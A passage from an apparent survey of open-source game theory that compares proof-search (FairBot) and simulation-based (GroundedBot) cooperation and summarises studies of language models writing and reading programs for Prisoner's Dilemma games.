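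Proof search does better in this game, by the earlier argument for groups of three. Suppose each pirate's program cooperates if S proves that the other two cooperate, and otherwise hires a lawyer. At large budgets, all three cooperate. If one pirate switches to a program that sometimes defects, S cannot prove that this program cooperates. The other two then always hire lawyers, and the pirate who switched gets 9.

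### What each method requires

For two players, the main differences are:

| | FairBotₖ | GroundedBot |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | the opponent's code, and a short enough proof about it | a way to run the opponent |
| Against its copy | cooperates at large budgets | cooperates for any ε above 0 |
| Work against its copy | a search through texts of up to k symbols | about 1/ε simulations |
| Against DefectBot | always defects | cooperates with probability ε |
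| Against a program that never stops | stops and defects | usually never stops |

GroundedBot is more practical than FairBotₖ for most pairs of programs. It is easy to write and, as Cooper and colleagues note, works even if the opponent is a neural network that nobody can interpret. FairBotₖ gives a stronger guarantee because it cannot be exploited.

GroundedBot doesn't need to read the opponent's code, but the program it runs must be the one that plays. If the other player only answers queries, they could use a cooperative program to answer and a different one to play. GroundedBot couldn't detect this deviation, so cooperation would fail for the reason given by the theorem on undetectable deviations.

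### Programs written by language models

Language models can write programs for these games and read programs written by others. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well the models understand such code. They showed twelve models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the programs' names were hidden, and 84 per cent when all the names in the code were scrambled. Models did worse on programs that make random choices, as GroundedBot does.

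In a second experiment, the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs for both players and revised them over ten stages. At each stage the programs played ten rounds and could read each other's code. They used this access most at the first stage and much less afterwards, as the model settled on simple strategies similar to tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. The model adapted to the opponent mainly by rewriting its program between stages. Because these were repeated games, in which programs can respond to earlier rounds, the results provide little evidence about one-shot games.

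Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not use formal verification, and they leave open whether code written by language models can meet standards that a machine can check. Lin and colleagues' programs did not use proofs either. They describe the language model as an approximate interpreter of the opponent's code, which they present as a relaxation of formal proof. Such an interpreter can handle more programs than a proof search, but it can also be wrong, so a program that relied on it would lose FairBotₖ's guarantee.

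*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies cooperation without language models or proofs. Each player chooses a number, and their probability of cooperating rises with their own number plus γ times the other player's. Both players adjust their numbers in small steps to increase their own payoffs. If they start near the midpoint, where each cooperates with probability 1/2, they move towards cooperation when γ is above a threshold and towards defection when it is below.

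With the payoffs used here, the threshold is 1/2. A player who raises its probability of cooperating by p loses p units of payoff, and gains 2q units if the other player's probability rises by q. It therefore avoids a loss only if q is at least half of p. For the same reason, GroundedBot must copy its opponent at least half the time, which limits ε.

Todorov and colleagues also let the players learn how strongly to respond to each other. When the players started out not responding to each other, they did not reliably learn to cooperate.
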